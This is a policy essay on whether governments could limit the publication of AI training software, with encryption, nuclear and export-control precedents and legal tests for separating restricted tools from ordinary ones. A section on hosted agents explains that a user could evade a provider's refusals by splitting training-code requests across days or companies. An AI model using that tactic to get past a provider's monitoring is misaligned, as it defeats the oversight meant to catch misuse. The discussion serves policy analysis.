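Much of the newer public software for large training runs comes from developers with fewer chips. Over five days in February 2025, DeepSeek published tools it had built for its own models. DeepEP moves data between chips for a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. DualPipe schedules the stages of a training step so that chips spend less time idle. DeepGEMM is a library for fast low-precision arithmetic, and 3FS is a file system that feeds data to thousands of processors. Later that year, Z.ai published slime, its framework for reinforcement learning, and Moonshot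 published checkpoint-engine, which copies updated weights to many machines during this kind of training.

These releases cover several layers of the software stack, from the network up to the training loop. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia made with slower links to comply with American export rules, and it wrote some of this software to make up for the slow links. A publication limit that only the United States adopted would have left all of this software public, and an American start-up can now use it.

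It is hard to estimate how much time the releases saved anyone. DeepSeek described DualPipe in a paper two months before it published the code, so a capable team could have started on its own version when the paper came out. Download counts would not measure the time saved either, since an engineer may read a program for one idea and never run it.

### Secrecy by choice

Anthropic's handling of the METR study, published on 5 November 2026, is a clear recent example of a company guarding its methods. METR's staff saw historical data on how efficient Anthropic's methods were, how fully it used its chips and which employees had produced which gains, and they wrote a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

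In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. METR had the same worry, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

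The decision is evidence that well-informed people think such knowledge would help their rivals, but it doesn't show how much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position would guard its methods whatever it thought about safety. Much of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own AI models, which a competitor who read the whole report would still lack.

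A separate October 2026 agreement is less restrictive. It gives six METR employees access to Anthropic's systems and lets METR publish its risk assessments without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the exceptions, which include customer data and some details of model architecture.

Some companies have also become less open with model weights. The analyst firm RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety review to business, according to @IT's Japanese account, *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but its newer model Muse Spark is closed.

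Nobody seems to have measured directly how long AI training methods stay secret, so the best evidence comes from older industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned about their new technology, and reported in 1985 that competitors usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products, and training software is a process. In an earlier study, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators took, on average, about 70% as long as the original developer to bring out a competing product.

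AI secrets may well leak faster, because researchers change employers often and take much of what they know with them. But a rival who hears of a method still has to make it work on thousands of chips, and the Apertus engineers spent much of their time on faults that no paper would have mentioned.

### The comparison with nuclear secrets

Supporters of publication limits can point to nuclear weapons, where governments withheld technical knowledge for decades. In 1946 the United States passed a law that made information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. The secrecy was never complete. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, with the help of stolen designs. The historian David Holloway has estimated that the spying saved it one or two years. Estimates of how much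 time secret knowledge saved a state are rare, and in this case the Soviet Union also had to build an entire uranium and plutonium industry.

Nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did because the knowledge was hard to replace, easy to recognise and useless without rare facilities. Training software meets these conditions to varying degrees.

Nuclear knowledge was hard to replace because it rested on difficult experiments. Another country could learn the exact critical mass of plutonium, the amount that sustains a chain reaction, only by measuring it or stealing the figure. Training programs are easier to replace, as the Brown students showed with GPT-2, and coding agents that rebuild software make replacing them easier still. The know-how needed for large training runs is more like nuclear knowledge, since engineers acquire it by using scarce machines and watching them fail. But a ban on publication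 would affect little of that know-how, because most of it is never made public.

In both nuclear weapons and AI, the news that something works is a large hint. Physicists learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and OpenAI's rivals learned from its announcement of o1 that training models to reason at length worked. Limits on publishing software would not hide that a product works.

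Officials could usually recognise a nuclear secret, because few people have an innocent reason to read a table of critical masses or a technique for separating uranium isotopes. Even so, in 1979 a journalist pieced together much of the hydrogen bomb's design from unclassified sources. Some training software, such as Megatron-LM, is also recognisable, but the type of program is a poor guide to its importance. An optimizer is a few dozen lines of arithmetic, and its importance depends on how it performs in a large run. Muon looked like an entry in a hobby contest until companies tried it at scale. To restrict it before then, an official would have needed either to ban optimizers in general or to test Muon in a large run.

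Training software most resembles nuclear knowledge in its need for rare facilities. A correct bomb design is no use without enriched uranium or plutonium, and Megatron-LM is not much use without a large cluster. The comparison fails for nanochat, which is small enough to run without one. Encryption software, which the United States tried to control in the 1990s, needed no special facility, so training software lies somewhere between encryption and the bomb in this respect.

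Chips are also easier to get than enriched uranium. Companies rent them by the hour, and smugglers trade in them. Gomes cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 after it smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors.

The dependence on chips supports the view that governments could control chips and leave software alone. But if secrecy slowed gains in efficiency, chip controls would stay effective for longer. Measuring how quickly one company catches up with another would not capture that benefit.

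## How a limit on training software spreads to the tools used to write it

Someone who cannot download a training program can write one. The tools for the job are a programming language, a compiler, usually a numerical library and now a coding agent, and most people who use those tools have nothing to do with AI. That gives critics an argument that limits on training software will spread:

1. A limit on publishing a program does little if people can quickly write a substitute.
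2. People write substitutes with general-purpose tools.
3. The limit therefore either stays weak or extends to those tools.

The strength of the argument depends on how long a substitute takes to write and how fast it runs. Both differ greatly between a program that trains a small model on one machine and one that coordinates thousands of chips.

### Taking a small trainer apart

Microgpt grew out of several earlier projects by Karpathy, including nanoGPT, which is a better place to start because people use it for real work. NanoGPT has two main Python files of about 300 lines each, one defining a language model and the other training it. When it came out in early 2023, it could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight GPUs. It can be this short because it leaves most of the work to PyTorch, which has more than a million lines.

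A programmer without PyTorch would have to work out the gradients by hand, which is easier than it sounds. The model's last step turns a score for every possible token into a probability p. The gradient for each score is

gradient = p − 1 for the correct token, and p for every other token

At the start of microgpt's training, every token has a probability of about 1/27. The gradient is therefore about −0.96 for the correct token's score and +0.04 for each of the others. A step against the gradient raises the correct token's score and lowers the others.

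Nearly everything before that step is matrix multiplication, as Howard points out about Llama 3. If a layer computes Y = XW, where X holds the inputs and W the weights, and G holds the gradients for Y, then

gradient for W = Xᵀ × G

gradient for X = G × Wᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. A language model needs perhaps half a dozen more rules like these, all of them in textbooks. A competent student could write them in a few days, and could check each one by nudging a weight slightly and seeing whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. In 2015 Karpathy wrote a trainer this way for an older kind of text model. It took about 112 lines of Python with the numerical library NumPy and no framework, according to *Microgpt.dev*.

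Removing NumPy as well leaves microgpt, which does all its arithmetic one number at a time in plain Python. It is still only 200 lines, but it is extremely slow. At six operations per weight per token, its thousand steps need about 180 million operations and take about a minute, which is some three million operations a second. Nanochat's run, on about 11 billion tokens, needed around 4 × 10^19 operations, and each H100 performed about 350 trillion a second. The table shows roughly how long a run of that size would take with each set of tools, assuming that NumPy on a laptop performs 100 billion operations a second.

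| Trainer | Tools it needs | Length | Time for a run the size of nanochat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT or nanochat | Python, PyTorch, CUDA | 600 to 8,000 lines | 4 hours on eight H100s |
| Hand-written gradients | Python, NumPy | A few hundred lines | 13 years on a laptop |
| microgpt | Python | 200 lines | 400,000 years on a laptop |
| llm.c | C, CUDA | About 5,000 lines | About 4 hours on eight H100s |

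The last row shows that a programmer can get the speed back. In 2024 Karpathy and some volunteers wrote llm.c, which trains GPT-2 in C and CUDA without Python or PyTorch, and it was slightly faster than PyTorch on the same chips. It produced the $672 copy of GPT-2 about three months after Karpathy first published the code. It depended on a C compiler and Nvidia's CUDA tools, which engineers and scientists in many fields use.

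Karpathy is among the most skilled people in the field, and llm.c trains one family of models on one company's chips, while PyTorch handles almost anything. But only one person has to write such a program for others to use it. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Berlin, Doctorow (2011) described the same pattern with copy protection on software. An expert would find a way round the lock, then package it as a small file that anyone could run. A limit on publication would cover the substitute too, so someone would have to publish it from a country without the limit or break the law.

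### Software for thousands of chips

A model with 70 billion weights, the size of the largest Apertus model, does not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages, or about 1.1 terabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the run needs at least 14 of them to store these values, and more memory for the calculation.

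The program therefore has to divide the model. In the basic version, it splits W into a left half W₁ and a right half W₂ and puts them on different chips. Because XW is XW₁ and XW₂ side by side, each chip does half the multiplication, and then the chips exchange results. A good student could reproduce this version. Nvidia's researchers wrote in their 2019 paper on Megatron-LM that they needed to add only a few communication commands to ordinary PyTorch code.

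Keeping such a program fast and reliable is much harder. Chips sit idle during each exchange unless the program gives them other work, and with thousands of chips, failures are frequent. When Meta's engineers trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, they counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Their software had to detect each failure and restart from a recent saved copy, and it still kept the machines productive more than 90% of the time.

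In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) list other requirements for pretraining at this scale, including engineering teams that can handle supercomputers and datasets the size of the web. General-purpose tools supply none of these. Companies such as DeepSeek have written much of their own large-scale software, so a team without Megatron-LM could replace it. To do so, the team would need experienced engineers and a big cluster for testing.

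The argument that limits on training software spread to the tools used to write it is strongest for small training programs. This is a problem for regulators, because a hidden developer with fewer chips could manage with something like nanoGPT or llm.c. A software limit would hold best for large training programs, but governments have less need for it there because the chip controls and code inspections in MIRI's draft already cover them.

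Software that trains one model across many small sites is an exception. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) suggests that gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards, as volunteers did for the protein-simulation project Folding@home. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published the same year, makes this more practical. Each site trains alone for about 500 steps before the sites average their changes, which cuts communication roughly 500-fold. Chip controls could miss such a network. The averaging rule takes only a few lines of code, but making the network reliable over ordinary internet links takes skill, so withholding polished software might cause real delay.

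### What a weak limit still achieves

Supporters can accept that people will write substitutes and still argue that a weak limit adds cost and delay. At the threefold yearly trend, a substitute that runs at a tenth of the original's speed sets back a developer with a fixed number of chips by about 2.1 years. That delay could matter in an emergency, but it happens only once and shrinks as people improve the substitute.

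Slowing the yearly rate of improvement would help much more, because the benefit would grow with time. Publication probably affects that rate. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun start from the previous record-holder's public code, which is a large part of why their improvements have built on one another so quickly. A ban on publishing such code would break up that collaboration even if every entrant could still write a trainer alone, and it would not require limiting Python or compilers.

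A limit that a determined person could get around can still stop most law-abiding people from sharing their work. This is the best answer to the claim that a limit must either stay weak or extend to general tools. The limit would have less effect on the leading companies, which already keep their best methods private and would go on improving them unless a separate rule stopped the research.

### From Megatron-LM to a homework exercise

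Megatron-LM is the easiest case for a regulator because it has almost no use outside AI. Losing it would hurt university groups and public projects such as Apertus. Tan and colleagues credit it and similar open code with making training on supercomputers efficient. Copies have been public since 2019, so a limit would mainly withhold new versions. Old copies would keep working on old chips but need more and more fixes to run on new ones.

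PyTorch is a much harder case. Much of the applied research that MIRI's draft permits runs on it, so restricting the whole framework would hinder work the draft is meant to protect. A regulator might restrict only the parts that split a large model across many chips. But meteorologists who train large weather models use those parts too, and llm.c shows that a small training program can work without PyTorch.

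Whether a limit should cover a matrix library depends on the library. NumPy contains no training code, and Tan and colleagues name it among the libraries that helped free science from proprietary software. Restricting it would hurt millions of people without stopping anyone from using microgpt or llm.c. DeepSeek's DeepGEMM is also a matrix library, but few people outside AI need its very low precision. A limit could cover DeepGEMM and exclude NumPy if its drafters found wording that distinguished the two.

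Restricting ordinary compilers would be ruinous because every software project depends on them, and futile because millions of machines already have copies. MIRI does not ask for this. CUDA is different because Nvidia controls it and could in principle build checks into its compiler or driver. Those checks would also run on the machines of physicists and video editors.

Homework is a hard case because the same exercise can be a lesson or research. Stanford's course on building language models from scratch publishes its assignments, in which students write a model and an optimizer, and later fast GPU code and a program that trains on several GPUs. These assignments reproduce known methods, and MIRI's draft restricts improvements, so most of the course would probably be lawful. But the course has also run a leaderboard for the lowest loss within a fixed amount of computation. A student who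 topped it with a new idea would have done a tiny version of the research that MIRI most wants to stop. The draft's ban on teaching and publishing Banned research has no exception for classrooms.

### Narrow rules or control of general computing

Scher and colleagues expect their research limits to be somewhat broad within AI but hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". The hard cases give that hope some support, because rules confined to new training methods and large-scale training code would not cover NumPy, compilers or most of PyTorch.

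Other parts of the draft would affect people outside AI more directly. The treaty's technical body could limit the numerical precision at which monitored chips run, to tell AI work from other work. According to the draft's notes, military and intelligence data centres could exceed the 16-chip limit while doing nothing connected with AI, and would still need some form of inspection. However, these effects come from the controls on chips and would exist even if the draft did not restrict software.

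Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, gave a general reason to doubt that such rules stay narrow. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except a forbidden one. The nearest thing is a computer with hidden software that watches its owner and blocks certain programs. Lawmakers assume they can remove one unwanted program from a computer, just as they can ban hands-free phones in cars and still have cars. When the first rule fails, officials add another to support it. Doctorow's example was copy protection. Publishers encrypted files, then had to stop people finding the keys, and then had to stop them telling others how they had done it.

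Nvidia once tried something close to Doctorow's impossible machine. In 2021 it sold a graphics card whose driver was meant to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed it completely. The cards ran games normally throughout. The limit slowed miners for a year or so and did little harm to other users, which is roughly what a supporter of weak limits would predict.

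Copyright law has also spread less than Doctorow feared. In 1998 the United States banned tools made for breaking copy protection, but debuggers and compilers stayed legal. Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act a few weeks after Doctorow attacked it in the talk. People went on copying films and music, and governments mostly put up with it. Similarly, the United States began to relax its encryption controls in 1996 and never extended them to programming tools. Governments have often tolerated some evasion of a limit rather than extend it.

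Those precedents may not hold for AI. Doctorow thought copyright laws were careless because few politicians cared about copyright, and he expected much harder fights once computers made possible things people feared. A government that believed an unlicensed program could lead to human extinction would not tolerate much evasion. Doctorow also admitted that some programs would alarm even him, but he thought banning them would not work.

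Howard applied a similar argument to AI in 2023. Training uses the same kind of GPUs that people use for games, so Howard concluded that enforcing limits on training would require surveillance of every computer in the world. This adds to Howard's case for laws that regulate only the use of AI. MIRI also objects to monitoring home computers, but would restrict research now so that such monitoring never becomes necessary.

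The dispute therefore depends on whether training methods will keep improving if governments do nothing. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher who studies chip controls, the host expects home computers to become a concern within a decade or two, later than MIRI's threefold trend implies. If methods do keep improving, Howard's approach would leave governments unable to prevent dangerous training, and MIRI's would need to last for decades. If progress levels off, chip controls would be enough and MIRI's research limits would be unnecessary.

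### Coding agents as builders of training software

Coding agents are the strongest current example of a general-purpose tool that defeats a limit on training software. People mostly sell and use them to write business software, but agents now also do a large share of the work of AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its staff's use of agents, estimated that the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The table shows how success rates varied between kinds of work. It combines OpenAI's figures with others that appear in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

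| Kind of work | Share of tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents were weakest at the work closest to large-scale training software. That fits the contrast between llm.c and Megatron-LM, and it suggests that an agent cannot yet give a small team everything it needs for a huge training run. But the figures probably understate how much agents help with ordinary trainers, because they come from work inside one of the most complicated AI code bases and count only tasks that an agent finished alone. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that those choices may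 have changed as the agents improved.

The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A month of that would cost around $50,000, roughly the value of the cloud computing that the Brown students used to copy GPT-2. The same researchers said that the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people. Agents have made it much cheaper to turn an idea into working code, so a limit that covered code but let researchers publish papers would now achieve very little.

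Agents can also write code for chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training the Gemini models. The change made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists had used agents that year to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that had previously taken volunteer teams years. Mostly working clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs also appeared. TechSpot explained that games suit agents because a computer can automatically check each attempt against the original. Training libraries can also be checked automatically. An agent can run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the losses at every step, and it can test a gradient by changing a weight slightly and measuring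 how the loss changes. Anyone who kept an old copy of a withdrawn library could use it to check a replacement.

### Limiting hosted and downloadable agents

MIRI's proposal treats running existing models as a lesser problem. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running them did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer, but that AI able to automate much of AI development would call for controls on running models as well as training them. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI has reached that point or is close to it. By MIRI's reasoning, an agreement written today might have to cover coding agents.

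With a hosted agent, the company that runs the model can see each request and refuse it. Many AI companies already watch for users who are trying to make biological weapons, although Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is. Filtering requests for training software would be much harder because nearly all of them are legitimate. A climate scientist and a hidden AI project might both ask for a function that multiplies matrices on two GPUs. Someone expecting a refusal could also split the work into requests made on different days, perhaps to different companies, for the data loader, the matrix code and the rule that updates the weights.

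To catch that, a provider would have to read whole projects and connect requests over time. It already has much of the data. Tan and colleagues point out that people usually get the best agents through subscriptions that require the company's own software, which records their instructions, corrections and sometimes sensitive files from their computers. A limit on agents would turn those records into a means of enforcement. A provider could instead reserve help with training code for approved customers, which would be less intrusive but would shut out students and start-ups. Either rule would also have to apply inside the AI companies, whose researchers are probably the heaviest users of agents for this work.

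The developer of a downloadable agent can't refuse individual requests, so it would have to remove the agent's ability to write training software before releasing the weights, for example by leaving machine-learning code out of the training data. The model might still work out how to write a trainer from its general knowledge of Python and calculus. Users could probably also teach it what the developer had left out, using the kind of cheap fine-tuning that changed Qwen 2's answers in Howard's example.

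A regulator who found this inadequate could ban the release of capable coding models altogether. Howard argues that the reasoning behind such limits leads to a ban, because the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to offer it only through a narrow hosted service. The limit would then extend from training software to nearly every kind of open-weight model, since most strong language models can write code.

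Chip controls could reduce the need to restrict coding tools. The recommended set-up for running Kimi K3, 64 or more processors, would probably exceed MIRI's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would know about it and could check how its owner used it. But smaller coding models run on a single workstation, and they are improving too. To stop one of them from writing training software, officials would need control over the workstation itself, which would make it the kind of locked computer Doctorow warned about.

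## Legal tests for separating restricted tools from ordinary software

A limit on training software needs a legal test that separates Megatron-LM from an ordinary compiler. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with encryption, hacking tools and programs that break copy protection. Their experience suggests how various tests would classify Megatron-LM, PyTorch and a compiler, all of which were used in the Apertus run.

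### Capability

A capability test covers software according to what it can do, regardless of what its developer intended. Until the end of 1996, for example, the US State Department treated encryption software as a munition if it had the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", and required a licence to send it abroad. It exempted software that used similar mathematics only to check that a message was genuine.

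Officials soon applied the rule to programs that contained no encryption. In May 1995 the National Security Agency (NSA) told NCSA, a computing centre at the University of Illinois, that distributing its web server program broke the same laws as distributing the encryption program PGP. The web server had only "hooks", places where it called publicly available encryption code. The developers of Apache, a free web server built on NCSA's code, had hardly changed the part with the hooks, and they then removed every version of their program before 0.6.5.

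Hooks could sometimes be exported. In *Re* (1995), a message to a mailing list for encryption enthusiasts, a programmer reported getting a licence to export a general-purpose hook. But the message also quotes a user who had asked Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, to publish a file-encryption program with the encryption taken out. Blaze refused because AT&T's lawyers thought the export rules covered the hooks too.

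The government had a reason to care about hooks, since a program with a hook for encryption can become an encryption program in minutes. Its regulations came to call such a hook an open cryptographic interface, meaning a mechanism that lets customers insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Microsoft dealt with the problem by making Windows accept only encryption modules that Microsoft had digitally signed. After the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls in December 1996, several companies and other commenters asked for looser treatment of programming interfaces, according to *Export licensing*, by the department's export-control bureau, BXA (now the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS).

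Companies could get quick approval to export weak encryption, so many sold two versions of their products. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, while the export version kept only 40 bits secret. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a computer that tries a million keys a second gets through every 40-bit key in about 13 days but would need about 10^25 years for every 128-bit key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Many Americans used the weak version too, because downloading the strong one took extra steps.

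Some development of encryption software moved abroad. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the encryption, and the calls to it, from an exportable release of Kerberos, its network login system. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, wrote replacement encryption code and put the calls back. Young and Tim Hudson later wrote SSLeay, a free library for secure web connections that developed into OpenSSL, which much of the web now depends on. In 1999 the American company RSA Security hired both of them to build encryption products in Brisbane.

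In January 2000, while fighting lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger over the publication of code, the government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports. The January rules, reproduced in EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, let people export freely licensed encryption source code without a review. According to a BIS chart, the publisher only had to send officials a copy or the internet address. In October a further rule, announced in the Federal Register (2000), ended a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

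The weakened versions caused trouble long after the rules that produced them were gone. In 2015 many web servers still accepted export-grade keys, and researchers found two ways to exploit this. In the FREAK attack, someone who controlled part of the network altered a browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which several browsers accepted because of a bug, and the attacker could break that key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted were vulnerable. The Logjam attack, disclosed two months later, used a similar trick against another key exchange method, but it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself.

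The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law that let developers publish a training library only if it were capped, for example at 16 chips. The cap would not create the same kind of security hole, because a training program does not negotiate its strength with an unknown computer. But developers would have to maintain two versions, and the capped one could stay in use for years after the law changed.

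Parts of the capability test still apply. Under BIS's guidance *Is my item classified under Category 5, Part 2 of the EAR?*, a program can count as an encryption item even if the operating system or an outside library does the encrypting. BIS still treats products with an open cryptographic interface as a separate class with extra conditions. The regulations also cover the re-export of foreign products that contain American encryption code or were built with American toolkits, although BIS authorises much of this trade without a new licence.

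A capability test for AI might restrict any software that can train a neural network, including Megatron-LM, PyTorch, the 200-line microgpt and many university programming assignments. A compiler trains nothing on its own, so the test would not cover it unless lawmakers added an equivalent of the open-interface rule. They would have a reason to add one, because anyone can plug a training program into Python or a compiler as easily as 1990s users could plug encryption into a web server.

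Encryption was also easier to regulate than AI training software, because scrambling a message is a distinct function and key length is a fairly good measure of the encryption's strength. Engineers use the same arithmetic as AI training to fit models of bridges and engines. A rule could be limited to software used to train language models, but it would still cover PyTorch and Megatron-LM.

### Special design

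A special-design test covers software only if its developer built it for a restricted function. The best-documented case involves the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the rules to the Arab Spring, when activists found that repressive governments were using Western spying software against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the Arrangement's control list.

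The definition of intrusion software covered software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection or defeat protective measures, if it also extracted data or made a program carry out external instructions. Members chose to control software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. The main target was the kind of toolkit that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies.

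*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Commerce Department's draft of the American rule in the Federal Register, would have required a licence to export the products it covered to any country except Canada. These included products for penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their own systems and find weaknesses. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The drafters tried to protect general-purpose tools with a note to the definition that excluded, for example, debuggers and software for taking other programs apart.

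Security researchers objected that defenders need the same specially designed tools as attackers. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the example of the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which antivirus companies run captured malicious software to study it. The draft covered sandboxes because they are specifically designed to communicate with intrusion software. He made the same point about deliberately flawed programs that teachers use to train students, and about Metasploit and Nmap, two free tools that security testers rely on. Cisco had just released a program that broke into a piece of ransomware to recover victims' files, and that program met every part of the definition of intrusion software.

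Bratus also objected to the effect on teaching. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export, even in a New Hampshire classroom, and many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign. The exemption for published work would not have covered research under a confidentiality agreement, which was often the only way to get access to a company's equipment.

The department received almost 300 comments and shelved the draft. The American delegation failed to change the Wassenaar text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The members narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and software that only installs authorised updates.

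The United States adopted the revised text in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule lets exporters send the controlled items to most destinations without a licence, but restricts exports to certain governments and countries. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) gives its final starting date as 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

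Supporters of special design can point out that the final rule is fairly narrow and that BIS expected it to have minimal impact. Some of the 2015 trouble also came from the American drafting. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2015), Britain's implementation of the same international text left out several kinds of security research that the American draft could have covered. But the better wording did not remove the underlying difficulty. Just Security, a website on national-security law, describes how hard it is to write a rule that covers the spying product FinFisher but not rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) or automatic updaters. Hinck notes that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern rulers continued even though the control was in European Union law from 2015.

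The phrasing matters as much for AI. If lawmakers copied the 2013 formula, they would restrict software specially designed for the generation, operation or delivery of powerful models, or for communication with them. "Generation" would cover Megatron-LM, "operation" the programs that run finished models, "delivery" download tools, and "communication" a chat app. The formula would also cover the tools that safety researchers use to examine models, which are the closest counterpart to the malware sandbox. A rule limited to generation would exclude most of these programs.

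Whether such a rule covered PyTorch would depend on the design purpose it specified. PyTorch's developers built it for neural networks, so a rule about training neural networks in general would cover it. A rule about training a single language model across thousands of chips would cover Megatron-LM but probably not PyTorch as a whole, although PyTorch includes modules designed for that purpose. An ordinary compiler would be free under either rule, but XLA, a compiler Google designed for machine learning, probably would not be.

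### Primary purpose

Lawmakers can also look at what a tool is mainly for. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the United States passed in 1998, prohibits trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its makers "primarily designed or produced" it to get round a lock
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that
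- the seller markets it for that use

The test worked against products with an obvious function. Film studios used it against DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, in the Corley case. 321 Studios argued that people bought its DVD-copying software to back up their own discs, but in 2004 a federal judge ruled the software illegal, and the company closed within months. The law contains exceptions for encryption research, for security testing and for making one program work with another. Another provision frees makers of computers and electronics from having to design their products to respond to any particular lock, which is one reason the ban did not extend to compilers and general-purpose computers.

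Companies also tried to use the law against ordinary competitors. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued the maker of a cheaper universal remote control, and the printer company Lexmark sued a supplier of chips for refilled toner cartridges. Chamberlain and Lexmark both lost on appeal in 2004, but only after years in court. In 2020 the American record industry used the same law to get youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, removed from the code-hosting service GitHub for a few weeks.

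Britain has recently applied a similar idea to AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. The section does not use the word "primary", but it covers only things that their maker made or adapted for the forbidden use. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

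The section is law but was not in force when the first parts of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026. A later copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as prospective, meaning ministers had not set a start date. In February, ministers added related offences to the bill, covering making, adapting or supplying tools presented as generating intimate images (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026). The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists provisions on such tools among those already in force.

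Offenders take off-the-shelf image models and train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Investigators at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for this use and "will not criminalise AI developers". The law therefore applies to the altered model and any script written for the purpose, but the general software that most offenders would use to alter the model stays legal.

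A purpose test works for models built to make abuse images because only investigators and authorised testers have a lawful reason to own one. Training a large language model is not wrong in itself, so lawmakers would have to say which training is forbidden before the test could apply to training software. They might, for example, forbid any run above MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia built Megatron-LM for runs of that size, so it would probably fail the test. PyTorch would pass because most of its users train much smaller models, and a compiler would pass too.

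Purpose is also easy to disguise, because courts infer it from documentation, advertising and internal messages. A developer could add a weather-forecasting example to a training library and describe it as scientific software. New methods would often pass a purpose test without any disguise. For example, entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun wrote their programs to train a very small model quickly.

### Scale or performance

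Numerical limits are common in export law because officials can check them. BIS defines advanced chips partly by such limits, and includes NAND memory chips, the kind in memory cards, if they have 128 or more layers. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

Hardware tends to outgrow such limits. In the 1990s American exporters needed permission to send fast computers to about 50 countries. Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded the limit in 1999, and the government raised it in early 2000. A regulator would instead have to keep lowering MIRI's thresholds as methods improved.

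Applying a number to software is harder, because a program doesn't have a FLOP count until somebody runs it. A regulator could measure how well the program uses many chips:

efficiency = speed on N chips / (N × speed on one chip)

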